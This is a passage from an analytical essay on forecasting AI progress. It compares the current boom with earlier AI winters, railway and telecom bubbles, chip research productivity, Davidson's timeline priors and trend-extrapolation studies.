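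Another six months of data would separate the two paths in the table much better, but by then the compounding path would be running at more than four times the old pace. Measurements also arrive late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in mid-July, sixteen weeks before. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but the same delay would matter far more if progress were compounding.

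An early pause would also delay useful products and research because of a danger that might be years away. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below one half, and warns that small changes in the acceleration can shift the date a lot. He rejects both plans that assume such a researcher will arrive after 2027 and plans with no fallback if it hasn't arrived by then.

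## Which past booms and research fields are comparable

A self-improvement loop needs chips, electricity and continued funding as well as ideas. Past cases may help show whether present investment and research can sustain AI progress for another five years, to the end of 2031. Forecasters have reached different answers by comparing today's boom with earlier waves of AI, with railways and telecoms, with other research fields, and with ambitious scientific goals in general.

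### Earlier AI booms

Senator's *Implications for AI Research* compares the language-model boom with the expert-systems boom of the 1980s. An essay in Technology's Stories describes AI's whole history as a cycle in which booms "have always been followed by busts", though that claim is based on only two or three cases.

The earliest comparable case is machine translation. In 1954 an IBM computer translated 49 selected Russian sentences using a vocabulary of 250 words, and American agencies began funding research into translating Russian documents automatically. Ten years later they set up a committee, ALPAC, to review the work. *ALPAC* (Hutchins, 1996) summarises the committee's November 1966 report, which found the unedited translations slow to read and sometimes wrong. The air force's machine system took 109 days to deliver an edited document, while outside contractors took at least 65.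 There was also no shortage of human translators, since one government service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month.

According to *Automatic Language Processing and Computational Linguistics*, a chapter of the committee's report (National Academies Press), the government had spent about $20 million in ten years, more than it paid for translation in a single year. Hutchins thinks only $12–13 million of this went to American research on machine translation. Substantial funding then stopped for about twenty years, although two university projects survived into the 1970s. A third, which the committee had singled out for criticism, had already lost its funding in 1963.

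In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review AI. Lighthill's report, published the next year, found that no part of the field had produced the major impact its researchers had promised, and the government ended support for AI at most universities. Large-scale British funding returned only in 1983, with a £350 million computing programme called Alvey. In the United States, DARPA cancelled a $3 million-a-year speech recognition contract in 1974.

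The historian Thomas Haigh argues in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, that AI research grew steadily throughout the 1970s, a period many accounts call the first AI winter. He cites the membership of SIGART, then the main American association for AI researchers, which rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978. These figures do not measure research funding, but they do show that the field was not collapsing.

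Haigh does accept that the next winter happened, and describes it in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM. It followed a boom in expert systems, programs that applied rules drawn from specialists' knowledge. One, XCON, saved the computer maker DEC an estimated $40 million in six years, and by 1985 companies were spending over $1 billion a year on AI. In 1987 cheaper general-purpose workstations destroyed the market, worth about half a billion dollars, for the specialised computers that ran much of this software. Many expert systems also cost too much to maintain and made absurd mistakes on unusual inputs. Haigh reports in another column for the same magazine that attendance at AI conferences fell from its 1986 peak until about 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s.

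This record makes a bust quite likely at some point but is little help in predicting when. The machine-translation boom lasted twelve years and the expert-systems boom about seven. The present boom, if it began in 2012, has already outlasted both. Losing funding also doesn't necessarily stop progress, at least on a narrow measure. Chess programs gained more than 40 rating points a year through both slumps.

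Today's AI developers have far more sources of money than the translation researchers did. A single committee could end the translation boom because a few agencies were paying for it, whereas AI companies now earn billions of dollars a quarter from customers. But today's developers are also more vulnerable to funding cuts. Much of the research of the 1970s could continue on university salaries and modest computers, while the recent trend in AI depends on training runs that use about five times as much compute each year, so a funding cut like the one the field survived in 1974 could break it.

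### Railways and telecom fibre

Some people compare AI with infrastructure booms because so much of the investment goes into data centres. In 2002 the economist Carlota Perez gave a hopeful account of such booms, arguing that speculative bubbles often pay for networks that become most useful after the crash.

British railways fit that description. In 1846 Parliament passed more than 260 acts for new railway companies, which planned about 9,500 miles of line. Companies never built about a third of the lines authorised during the mania. Many investors had bought shares in instalments and had to keep paying as prices fell, and by 1850 railway shares had lost more than half their peak value. But people used the lines that did open, and passenger journeys rose from about 70 million in 1850 to more than 300 million in 1870.

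The telecom boom of the late 1990s depended partly on a mistaken extrapolation. Executives claimed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, which had been roughly true in 1995 and 1996. In 1998 Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T, estimated that it was doubling about once a year. Over three years, the faster rate would multiply traffic nearly 2,000-fold and the slower one eightfold. Companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable for traffic that was years away, and in 2002 WorldCom, one of the largest, went bankrupt. Most of the new fibre lay unused at first. But traffic kept growing, and the spare capacity later made it cheaper to carry.

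Investors can therefore lose most of their money while use of the technology keeps growing. On this comparison, the fall in AI shares in late 2026 is weak evidence about whether AI is useful. It matters for progress, though, because construction slows after a crash. Just as a railway that stopped building lines could still carry passengers, an AI company that stopped building data centres could still sell access to its existing models, but it could not keep increasing its training compute fivefold a year.

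AI chips also lose their value faster than railway track and fibre cable, which remain useful for decades. If a dollar buys 49% more chip performance each year, as Epoch AI estimates, then after five years it buys about seven times as much. Someone who bought a bankrupt company's chips in 2031 would therefore benefit far less than the buyers of unused fibre did, though the buildings and power connections would hold their value better.

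### Fields that need more and more researchers

Money for AI could also keep flowing but achieve less each year. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured this problem across the American economy by splitting growth into two parts:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

In their leading example, Moore's law held steady from 1971 to 2014, but by the end keeping up that pace took 18 times as many researchers as in 1971. The team estimated the number of researchers by dividing the chip industry's research spending by the average pay of highly educated workers. Research productivity fell by 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years. As with Deep Blue's rating, the graph shows steady progress but not the growing effort behind it.

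The figure of 18 depends on which spending counts. Other industry-wide measures in Bloom and colleagues' 2017 working paper range from 8 to 26, and a draft from January of that year gave 75. The choice of field matters much more. The working paper describes diminishing returns with a number, β. If A is the level of technology, research effort must grow in proportion to A^β to keep A growing at a constant rate.

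Suppose AI software becomes twice as efficient every year. Five more years at that pace would improve it 32-fold, so yearly research effort would have to grow by a factor of 32^β:

| Field that AI resembles | β | Growth in research effort needed over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 0.2 | 2 times |
| Listed American companies, judged by sales | 1.1 | 45 times |
| The whole American economy | 3.4 | 131,000 times |

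If AI research is like chip research, developers can easily supply the extra effort. Even the draft's figure of 75 would raise the requirement only from 2 times to 2.7 times. If AI research is like the economy as a whole, progress will soon slow sharply. That seems unlikely, because AI could hardly have kept up its pace since 2019 if returns were diminishing that fast, but the middle row is harder to rule out.

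Davidson (2021) applied this kind of growth model to AI in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, and he later took up the same question for software in his work on the self-improvement loop. In the terms of that loop, each doubling of chip density took about 1.15 times as much research as the one before, slightly below the 1.2 in the mildest case of the earlier example.

Growth can continue while research productivity falls. *Draft for comment*, an essay on the findings of Bloom and colleagues, makes this point against readers who take those findings as proof of stagnation. Research effort has to rise fast enough to compensate, as it did in chips for more than four decades.

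AI differs from these fields because AI models may do much of the research themselves. Better computers have long helped engineers to design chips, but they did not replace the engineers. If AI models can do most of AI research, even a 45-fold increase in labour might be possible, though experiments would still need chips. Research productivity can also rise before it falls, and nobody knows whether AI research has passed its peak. In cancer research, Bloom and colleagues found that the years of life saved per publication rose from 1975 until the mid-1980s and then declined.

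### Ambitious research goals

Davidson's 2021 report also uses a much broader class, made up of ambitious goals that researchers have pursued. Davidson asks when AI research will produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human for no more money. This question is narrower than whether progress will last. AI could improve for five years without becoming AGI, so a low probability of AGI does not imply a slump.

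Davidson imagines someone who has known since 1956 only how much effort went into AI and that it had not yet succeeded. Each year counts as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success:

1. Before the first trial, the forecaster gives it a chance of 1/N.
2. After n failures, the chance for the next trial falls to 1/(N + n).
3. The chance of at least one success in the next m trials is then

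m / (N + n + m − 1)

This version, which uses Davidson's preferred setting for how quickly failures should lower the estimate, is Gott's formula with N − 1 years added to the age. The extra years represent an initial belief that the goal would be hard. Without such a belief, the results are absurd. For example, if the chance of success in the first year was 50% (N = 2), a forecaster in 1956 should have been 91% sure of AGI within ten years.

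To choose N, Davidson looked at several reference classes. He listed 11 ambitious goals that scientists and engineers had reached, after a median of 75 years. Technologies that transform work and society have been rare enough to suggest a yearly chance below 1/130. He also capped the estimate so that the same method would not predict an implausible number of other breakthroughs. Unsolved mathematical conjectures have had about a 1/170 chance of being solved in any year. Davidson had the best data for this class but considered it the least relevant. He settled on about 1/300, with a plausible range from 1/1,000 to 1/100.

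What counts as a trial also matters. Davidson tried counting each 1% increase in the total years researchers had spent on AI, instead of each calendar year. He assumed that this total grew by 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research in general, so a year of AI research contains about 2.5 times as many trials as a typical year of research. He also tried counting increases in the compute used for the largest training run, starting from a dollar's worth in 1956. By one of his estimates, five doublings of compute are equivalent to one doubling of research effort, which makes each doubling of compute equivalent to about 3.3 typical years.

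The table applies these rules to the five years from the end of 2026. It converts every kind of trial into typical years and assumes that AGI has not arrived by then, that research effort keeps growing by 11% a year and that compute keeps growing fivefold.

| What counts as a trial | Start | Typical years so far (n) | Typical years by the end of 2031 (m) | Chance of AGI if N = 300 | Chance of AGI if N = 100 |
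|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 2000 | 26 | 5 | 1.5% | 3.8% |
| Calendar years | 1956 | 70 | 5 | 1.3% | 2.9% |
| Research effort | 1956 | 174 | 12 | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| Largest training run | 1956 | 240 | 38 | 6.6% | 10% |

Starting in 2000, roughly when enough computing power to match the brain became affordable, makes little difference if N is 300. Counting trials by training compute instead of calendar years changes the chance fivefold, because compute has been growing so much faster than the number of years. But the last row assumes that investment will continue, so it cannot be used as evidence for continued investment. If spending on the largest run stayed constant and compute grew only because chips improved by 49% a year, the chance for N = 300 would drop from 6.6% to 1.7%.

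Davidson himself put the chance of AGI by 2036 at 4% when counting calendar years, 8% when counting research effort and 15% when counting compute. His weighted estimate was 8%, and other choices he found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

*Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, a reader's critique, objects that nobody can say what the "first trial" of AI research was, let alone give it a sensible probability. Davidson replies that the trials are only a device for spreading probability over time, and that the results depend on the chosen inputs, not the device. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but the inputs are still a matter of judgment. His method also deliberately ignores how capable AI has become. By late 2026 models could often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, and a forecaster who has seen this has much more evidence than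 Davidson's method uses.

### Why counting cannot settle the choice

A forecaster with thousands of similar cases could test which reference class gave the best predictions, but AI has had only two earlier booms that most people would count. Laplace's rule, a standard way to estimate a chance from a few cases, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. If both booms ended in winters, the rule puts the chance that the present boom will do the same at 3/4. If the historian Haigh is right about the 1970s, only one of them did, and that argument alone lowers the estimate to 2/4. Neither estimate covers when a winter would begin.

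The cases are not independent either, so counting each one separately would exaggerate the evidence. The American and British cuts of the early 1970s affected researchers working on the same problems with similar methods, and Lighthill's report added to the doubts at DARPA.

People also choose the cases knowing how they ended. The railway mania and the telecom bubble are famous because investors lost fortunes. A list of memorable booms will therefore contain too many crashes and too few large investments that paid off without much drama, such as the spread of mobile phone networks. Someone who expects AI to succeed can instead list electricity, the car and the internet.

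Lists of research goals have the reverse problem, because failed fields leave little record. Six of the 11 successes on Davidson's list (55%) took 75 years or less. If researchers had also pursued 33 comparable goals for 75 years without reaching them, the share would fall to 6 of 44 (14%). Davidson tried to allow for this bias, but nobody has the list of forgotten failures needed to calculate the right correction.

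### Choosing a class more carefully

Using several reference classes keeps the forecast from depending on just one. In his central estimate, Davidson gave 30% of the weight to each of the three units of trial and 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. This makes disagreements easier to locate, since a critic can change one weight and see how the estimate changes. But he set the weights by intuition, and averaging four doubtful comparisons still gives a doubtful estimate, so the method is mainly useful for showing how wide the range is.

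Forecasters could also commit to a reference class before they know the outcome. Someone who thinks AI is like telecoms could write down now that spending on data centres will halve before 2032 and that growth in training compute will stall as a result. If spending halved but models kept improving at the old pace, the comparison would have failed, and the forecaster could not quietly switch to another. This would give later forecasters a record to learn from, but it does not help anyone choose a reference class today.

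The most useful way to compare past cases with AI is to ask why each turned out as it did and whether the same cause is present in AI. Translation research lost its funding because its few customers had a cheaper alternative. Telecom companies failed because they had borrowed against traffic that came too late. Chip progress continued because the industry kept expanding its research. A forecaster can check whether each cause applies to AI without deciding which boom AI most resembles. On that basis, the telecom boom seems the best guide to AI's finances, and chips the best guide to its research. Together they suggest that a shortage of money is more likely than a shortage of ideas to interrupt AI progress by 2031.

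People who understand the causes can still disagree. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI. Reasoning from causes also makes it easy to treat a favourite case as an exception. Kahneman's curriculum team could have given many reasons why it would finish sooner than other teams, and the outside view is valuable mainly because it leads people to doubt such reasons.

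A fair test of any reason for treating AI as an exception is whether it would have saved the earlier cases too. The railways and the makers of expert systems also had paying customers, which is one reason some people give for thinking AI is different. Another is that AI's progress is measurable, but chess programs improved measurably through two slumps without bringing the funding back. Both reasons carry some weight, since AI's revenue is far larger and its measures cover far more kinds of work, but on this evidence neither is enough to set the record aside.

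The claim that AI can do its own research is a better candidate for a difference from past booms, because railways and expert systems did not develop their own successors. No earlier case contradicts the claim, but the direct evidence for it comes from only about a year of results, mostly at one company.

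## What kept trends going and what ended them

Comparing many trends makes it easier to study why they last. Researchers have collected cost records for manufactured goods, from beer to transistors, and used them to test how well simple extrapolation would have worked.

### Evidence from many technologies

For *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues collected cost and production figures for 62 technologies, with 10 to 39 years of data on each. They fitted a curve to the data up to a past date and compared its forecast with what happened next, a method called hindcasting.

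Nagy and colleagues tested six formulas for forecasting cost. In a general form of Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. In Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 after studying aeroplanes, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production to date doubles. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law came close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it.

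The two laws nearly tied because production grew exponentially. If each doubling of total production cuts cost by 20%, and production doubles every two years, then cost falls by 20% every two years. Nobody can tell from such a record whether time or production was responsible for the fall in cost. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one law's forecast was far off, the other's usually was too, and in the same direction.

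If spending on AI stopped growing, progress would continue at its old pace under Moore's law but slow down under Wright's. Production rarely fell much in the data Nagy and colleagues studied, so the data contain little evidence about what happens when an industry stops expanding.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wrong an extrapolation is likely to be. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it moves by its average step, μ, plus a random shock, n:

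y(next year) = y(this year) + μ + n

The shocks never wash out, so a bad year raises every later cost. A forecaster starts from the latest figure and adds the average step for each year ahead. Let K be the typical size of a yearly shock, τ the number of years ahead, and m the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the average step. Apart from a correction for very short records, the typical error is

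K · √(τ + τ²/m)

The first term under the root comes from future shocks. The second comes from error in the estimated slope, and it grows with each additional year forecast and shrinks with more data.

The cost of solar modules, for example, fell by about 10% a year, with K at 0.15. The table gives the factor by which the actual cost would typically be above or below the forecast.

| Years ahead | Using 5 past yearly changes | Using 33 past yearly changes |
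|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 2.3 |

Farmer and Lafond checked the formula against 6,391 hindcasts for 53 technologies, each using six years of data and reaching up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with the length of the forecast, as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the simple formula implies, because faster or slower progress than usual tends to persist from one year to the next. After allowing for this, they estimated about a 5% chance that solar modules would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013.

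The 53 technologies are a favourable sample. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, including nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. The result therefore covers only technologies that kept improving overall, and a forecaster halfway through the record could not have known which ones those would be.

Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks, with the size of the shocks, K, roughly three quarters of the yearly improvement on the logarithmic scale. If that holds for an AI measure that has doubled annually for seven years, a forecast five years ahead would typically be wrong by about three doublings, after allowing for runs of good and bad years. The central forecast would be 32 times the present level, with about a one in three chance that the outcome falls outside a range of 4 to 256 times. This is only a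 rough guide to the uncertainty behind a smooth seven-year trend, because Farmer and Lafond tested costs, not abilities.

### Trend forecasts and expert judgment

Studies that grade old forecasts also tend to favour quantitative methods. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) studied nine features of forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon clearly affected accuracy. Quantitative methods gave the most accurate forecasts. But experts made the most predictions that eventually came true, so Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best for predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods for predicting when. Forecasts about computers and robots did better than others, but the reason was not clear from the data.

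Open Philanthropy commissioned a follow-up, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), on forecasts made at least ten years ahead. Mullins counted a forecast as a success if the event happened close enough to the predicted date, for example within three years for a ten-year forecast. By this standard, 38 of 80 quantitative trend forecasts succeeded (48%), compared with 10 of 61 expert forecasts (16%).

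That gap is less informative than it looks, because nearly all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 RAND report. The success rate of quantitative forecasts also varied widely between documents, from 2 in 10 for a United Nations study of agriculture to 19 in 28 for a NASA study of space. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* adds that some of the grading was odd. A 1975 forecast described the antennas that deep-space stations would have in 1985. Mullins marked it wrong by 13 years because the stations already had them in 1972. Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, advises against drawing major conclusions from it.

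Experts have done badly at picking breakthroughs. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. A panel later judged fewer than half of them good and timely forecasts, according to *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002). *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* finds that MIT's *Technology Review* also chose poorly, and suggests watching for components that improve rapidly, as computer chips did. This approach uses trends to decide where to look for breakthroughs, even if they cannot show what people will build.

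### Sudden jumps

Trend forecasts can also fail because progress jumps ahead of the trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in 2020, examined 38 trends for jumps equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and 20 of them had at least one. Twelve trends (32%) had a clear jump of more than a century's progress, such as the one nuclear weapons caused in the power of explosives.

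AI Impacts chose trends it expected to contain jumps, so 32% is more like an upper limit. A separate count, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, found 12 big jumps among 50 technologies. If a third of those jumps met the stricter standard, as its author supposes, the share would be 8%.

Some jumps came from smooth progress that crossed a threshold. Grace (2020) explains in *Discontinuous progress in history* that aeroplanes got steadily faster after 1903 without affecting the speed record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly that far. When one finally made the crossing in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the best passenger liner. A forecaster could have expected this jump, but only by following the speed and range of aeroplanes and not just the Atlantic record.

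AI may produce similar surprises when a model becomes reliable enough for a job. But the two AI trends AI Impacts examined showed no jump of more than ten years' progress. Chess ratings rose so smoothly that a program four years ahead of the trend stood out, and AlexNet was only a few years ahead of a very short trend in image recognition.

A jump can also be the start of faster growth. Grace counted 15 trends whose growth rate had changed sharply, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. She presents this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, forecasters who dismiss a surprising result as a one-off will often be wrong.

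### Seven cases side by side

The cost data cover many technologies but don't include what people hoped to achieve with them. There are few AI and robotics cases, but they include both the goal and the measure of progress.

| Case | Measure | Target | Source of growth | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Rating | Beating the world champion | Faster search and better chess knowledge | Stayed on trend; target reached in 1997 |
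| Brain-sized computers | Calculations per second for a fixed price | Humanlike ability | Cheaper chips | Moravec's hardware forecast held; robots late, reasoning early |
| Self-driving cars | Miles per disengagement | Driverless taxis in ordinary traffic | Fixing failures found on the road | Growth slowed; a limited service came years late |
| General-purpose robots | Mostly demonstrations, and ratings since 2024 | Varied manual work | Models trained on web data and recorded movements | Rapid recent gains; only narrow jobs so far |
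| Training compute | Calculations in the largest training run | More capable models | Mainly higher spending | Growth slower than first forecast, but still about fivefold a year |
| Benchmarks | Test scores | Useful ability | More compute and better training | Scores mostly beat forecasts; many tests saturated |
| Task length | 50% time horizon | Long projects without human help | More compute and reinforcement learning | Growth sped up; the link to everyday work is disputed |

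When people say a trend failed, they may mean that growth slowed, that growth continued but the target required a higher level than expected, or that growth continued but the measure stopped tracking the target. Each of these problems requires a different correction.

Growth in training compute slowed because no budget could keep up with a doubling every 3.4 months. When a trend slows, a forecaster can fit a new curve and accept a later date. Moravec instead had to raise the level of computing power that machines needed to reach, because his estimate of the brain's computing power increased a hundredfold. Computing power was growing fast enough that this caused only a short delay in his forecast.

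Fitting a new curve does not help when the measure stops tracking what is being forecast. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. The forecaster then needs a different measure, which may have only a few data points.

Self-driving cars had all three problems. The distance between disengagements grew more slowly after 2016, the cars needed to be far more reliable than a demonstration suggested, and in 2021 the reported distance fell while Waymo was already running driverless taxis elsewhere.

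The dispute over METR's time horizons also depends on which problem applies. A constant lag on office work would only raise the time horizon needed, but the widening gap that Naam reports would make the horizon a worse guide to that work. Repeated measurements of the same kinds of office task would show whether the gap is constant or widening.

### Six conditions

Six conditions could explain why some of these forecasts worked better than others, but each has a case that fits it badly.

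A measure close to the target makes the last step of a trend argument safer. Chess ratings described almost exactly what people wanted to predict, and Berliner's forecast was right to within a year. Miles per disengagement were also much closer to the target than the price of computation, but extrapolating them would have given a date several years too early. Companies could also change the figure by choosing different roads, which made it less reliable.

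A trend also needs inputs that can keep growing. The early forecasts for training compute failed because the inputs could not grow fast enough, while slower growth has lasted because developers could still raise the money. OpenAI stopped developing its robot hand because it lacked varied data on manual work, even though it could have bought more computing power. A forecaster has to identify which input is scarce, and that may be obvious only afterwards.

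Capabilities may not grow as fast as the inputs that drive them. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) concludes that exponential growth in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more calculations, could produce linear growth in capabilities, exponential growth or anything in between. Bloom and colleagues found that steady progress in chips came to require 18 times as many researchers.

Some trends continue because a new method arrives when progress from the old one slows. Reasoning models arrived just as the gains from larger pretraining runs began to fall short of expectations. The forecast in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* depends entirely on whether another breakthrough of that size will follow. Outsiders can rarely predict this, since developers have good reason to keep promising methods secret. Chess programs, however, reached the top level of play without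 a comparable change of method, by combining the same basic search with faster machines and more chess knowledge.

Quick and cheap checking helps developers learn from mistakes. AI has advanced especially fast in programming and mathematics, where software can mark an answer at once, whereas someone has to put the objects back before a robot can try again. Slow checking did not prevent progress at Waymo, though it may have delayed it and made it more expensive. Proving Waymo's cars safe takes hundreds of millions of miles, yet they now have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the city streets where they operate.

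It also helps if users can tolerate occasional failure, because the system then becomes useful at lower reliability. A programmer can benefit from a model that fails half the time if its mistakes are easy to spot, but nobody would run a taxi service with that failure rate. Tolerance for failure cannot make up for a task that is much harder to learn, however. Although a badly folded shirt hurts no one, driverless taxis reached the public before laundry-folding robots.

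Finally, funders need to see returns before they lose patience. Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI in 2022, and Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone less than two years later. If every company had given up when Ford did, the trend would have seemed to end there. Chess fits this condition less well, because its ratings kept rising through two slumps in AI funding, but chess programs needed far less money than today's training runs.

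### Tasks that AI cannot yet do

These conditions are easiest to apply when there is some progress to measure. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay for Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) accepts that extrapolation often works well for tasks that AI can already do to some extent. He argues that it underestimates progress on tasks that AI cannot do at all, because forecasters imagine a better version of the systems they know.

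In an influential 2013 economics paper, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne wrote that computers would be most useful where programmers could spell out what to do. Neural networks then learned many tasks that nobody could write down as rules. A 2016 table of what AI could and could not do, by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, did not mention programming, mathematics or answering questions.

Erdil makes the same criticism of a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. Acemoglu assumed that AI could affect 20% of tasks, that automating 23% of those would be worthwhile, and that it would save about 15% of their cost:

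0.20 × 0.23 × 0.15 ≈ 0.7%

Erdil thinks this estimate is reasonable for improved language models, but not for AI in ten years, which he expects to do many tasks that were impossible when Acemoglu wrote. Several later results fit his argument. In one, DeepMind's robot went from never closing the toolbox lid to closing it 93% of the time with the next model.

For tasks beyond current AI, Erdil starts from the human brain instead:

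1. Developers can already afford as much computation as a brain performs while a person grows up, so what they lack is a learning algorithm as good as the brain's.
2. Finding one will take a total amount of computation somewhere between what developers have already used, perhaps 10^30 operations, and an upper limit of 10^45, which comes from the energy available to evolution.
3. With no better information, each tenfold step in that range is equally likely to be the one that succeeds.
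4. If the total grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover three of the 15 steps, which gives a 20% chance of success.

Erdil halves this to 10% in case the model is wrong, then argues that the true chance should be significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation.

Very little constrains the answer. If the upper limit were 10^36 operations, the same calculation would give 50%. If developers had so far used only 10^26, which Erdil also considers possible, it would give 16%. There is no evidence that each tenfold step is equally likely. The method also still needs extrapolation, because the thousandfold increase is a trend forecast.

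Erdil's historical examples are also all cases in which AI did more than people expected. Household robots did less, even though Moravec, like Erdil, had reasoned from the brain. Erdil is better at predicting the order in which AI will learn tasks. He expects scientific reasoning to come before manual skill because of Moravec's paradox and the supply of data, and that order has held up well so far. His argument is a good reason not to treat a score of zero as a sign of slow progress, but it is a poor way to predict when AI will gain a particular ability.

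### How much seven cases can prove

Seven cases are far too few to establish a rule with six conditions. If each condition either holds or does not, there are 64 possible combinations, and seven cases can cover at most seven of them. Most of the conditions also come from these same cases, so their fit with some of the cases is not an independent test.

Even a simple rule that passed all seven tests would remain uncertain. By the formula Kalra and Paddock applied to cars, a rule that is right only 65% of the time has a 5% chance of passing seven independent tests. None of the six conditions passed all seven. The tests are also not independent, because training compute, benchmark scores and time horizons largely describe the same models. Several of the outcomes are still undecided.

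The cases are not a random sample either, because nobody has collected the many smaller AI forecasts that came true or failed unnoticed. Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies are a much larger sample, but they cover only costs and exclude the failures.

The conditions are therefore more useful for finding the weak point in a particular forecast than for giving it a probability. For example, someone who extends METR's trend line to 2028 should be able to say which input has to keep growing, who will pay for it, and how anyone will check work that takes a person several months.
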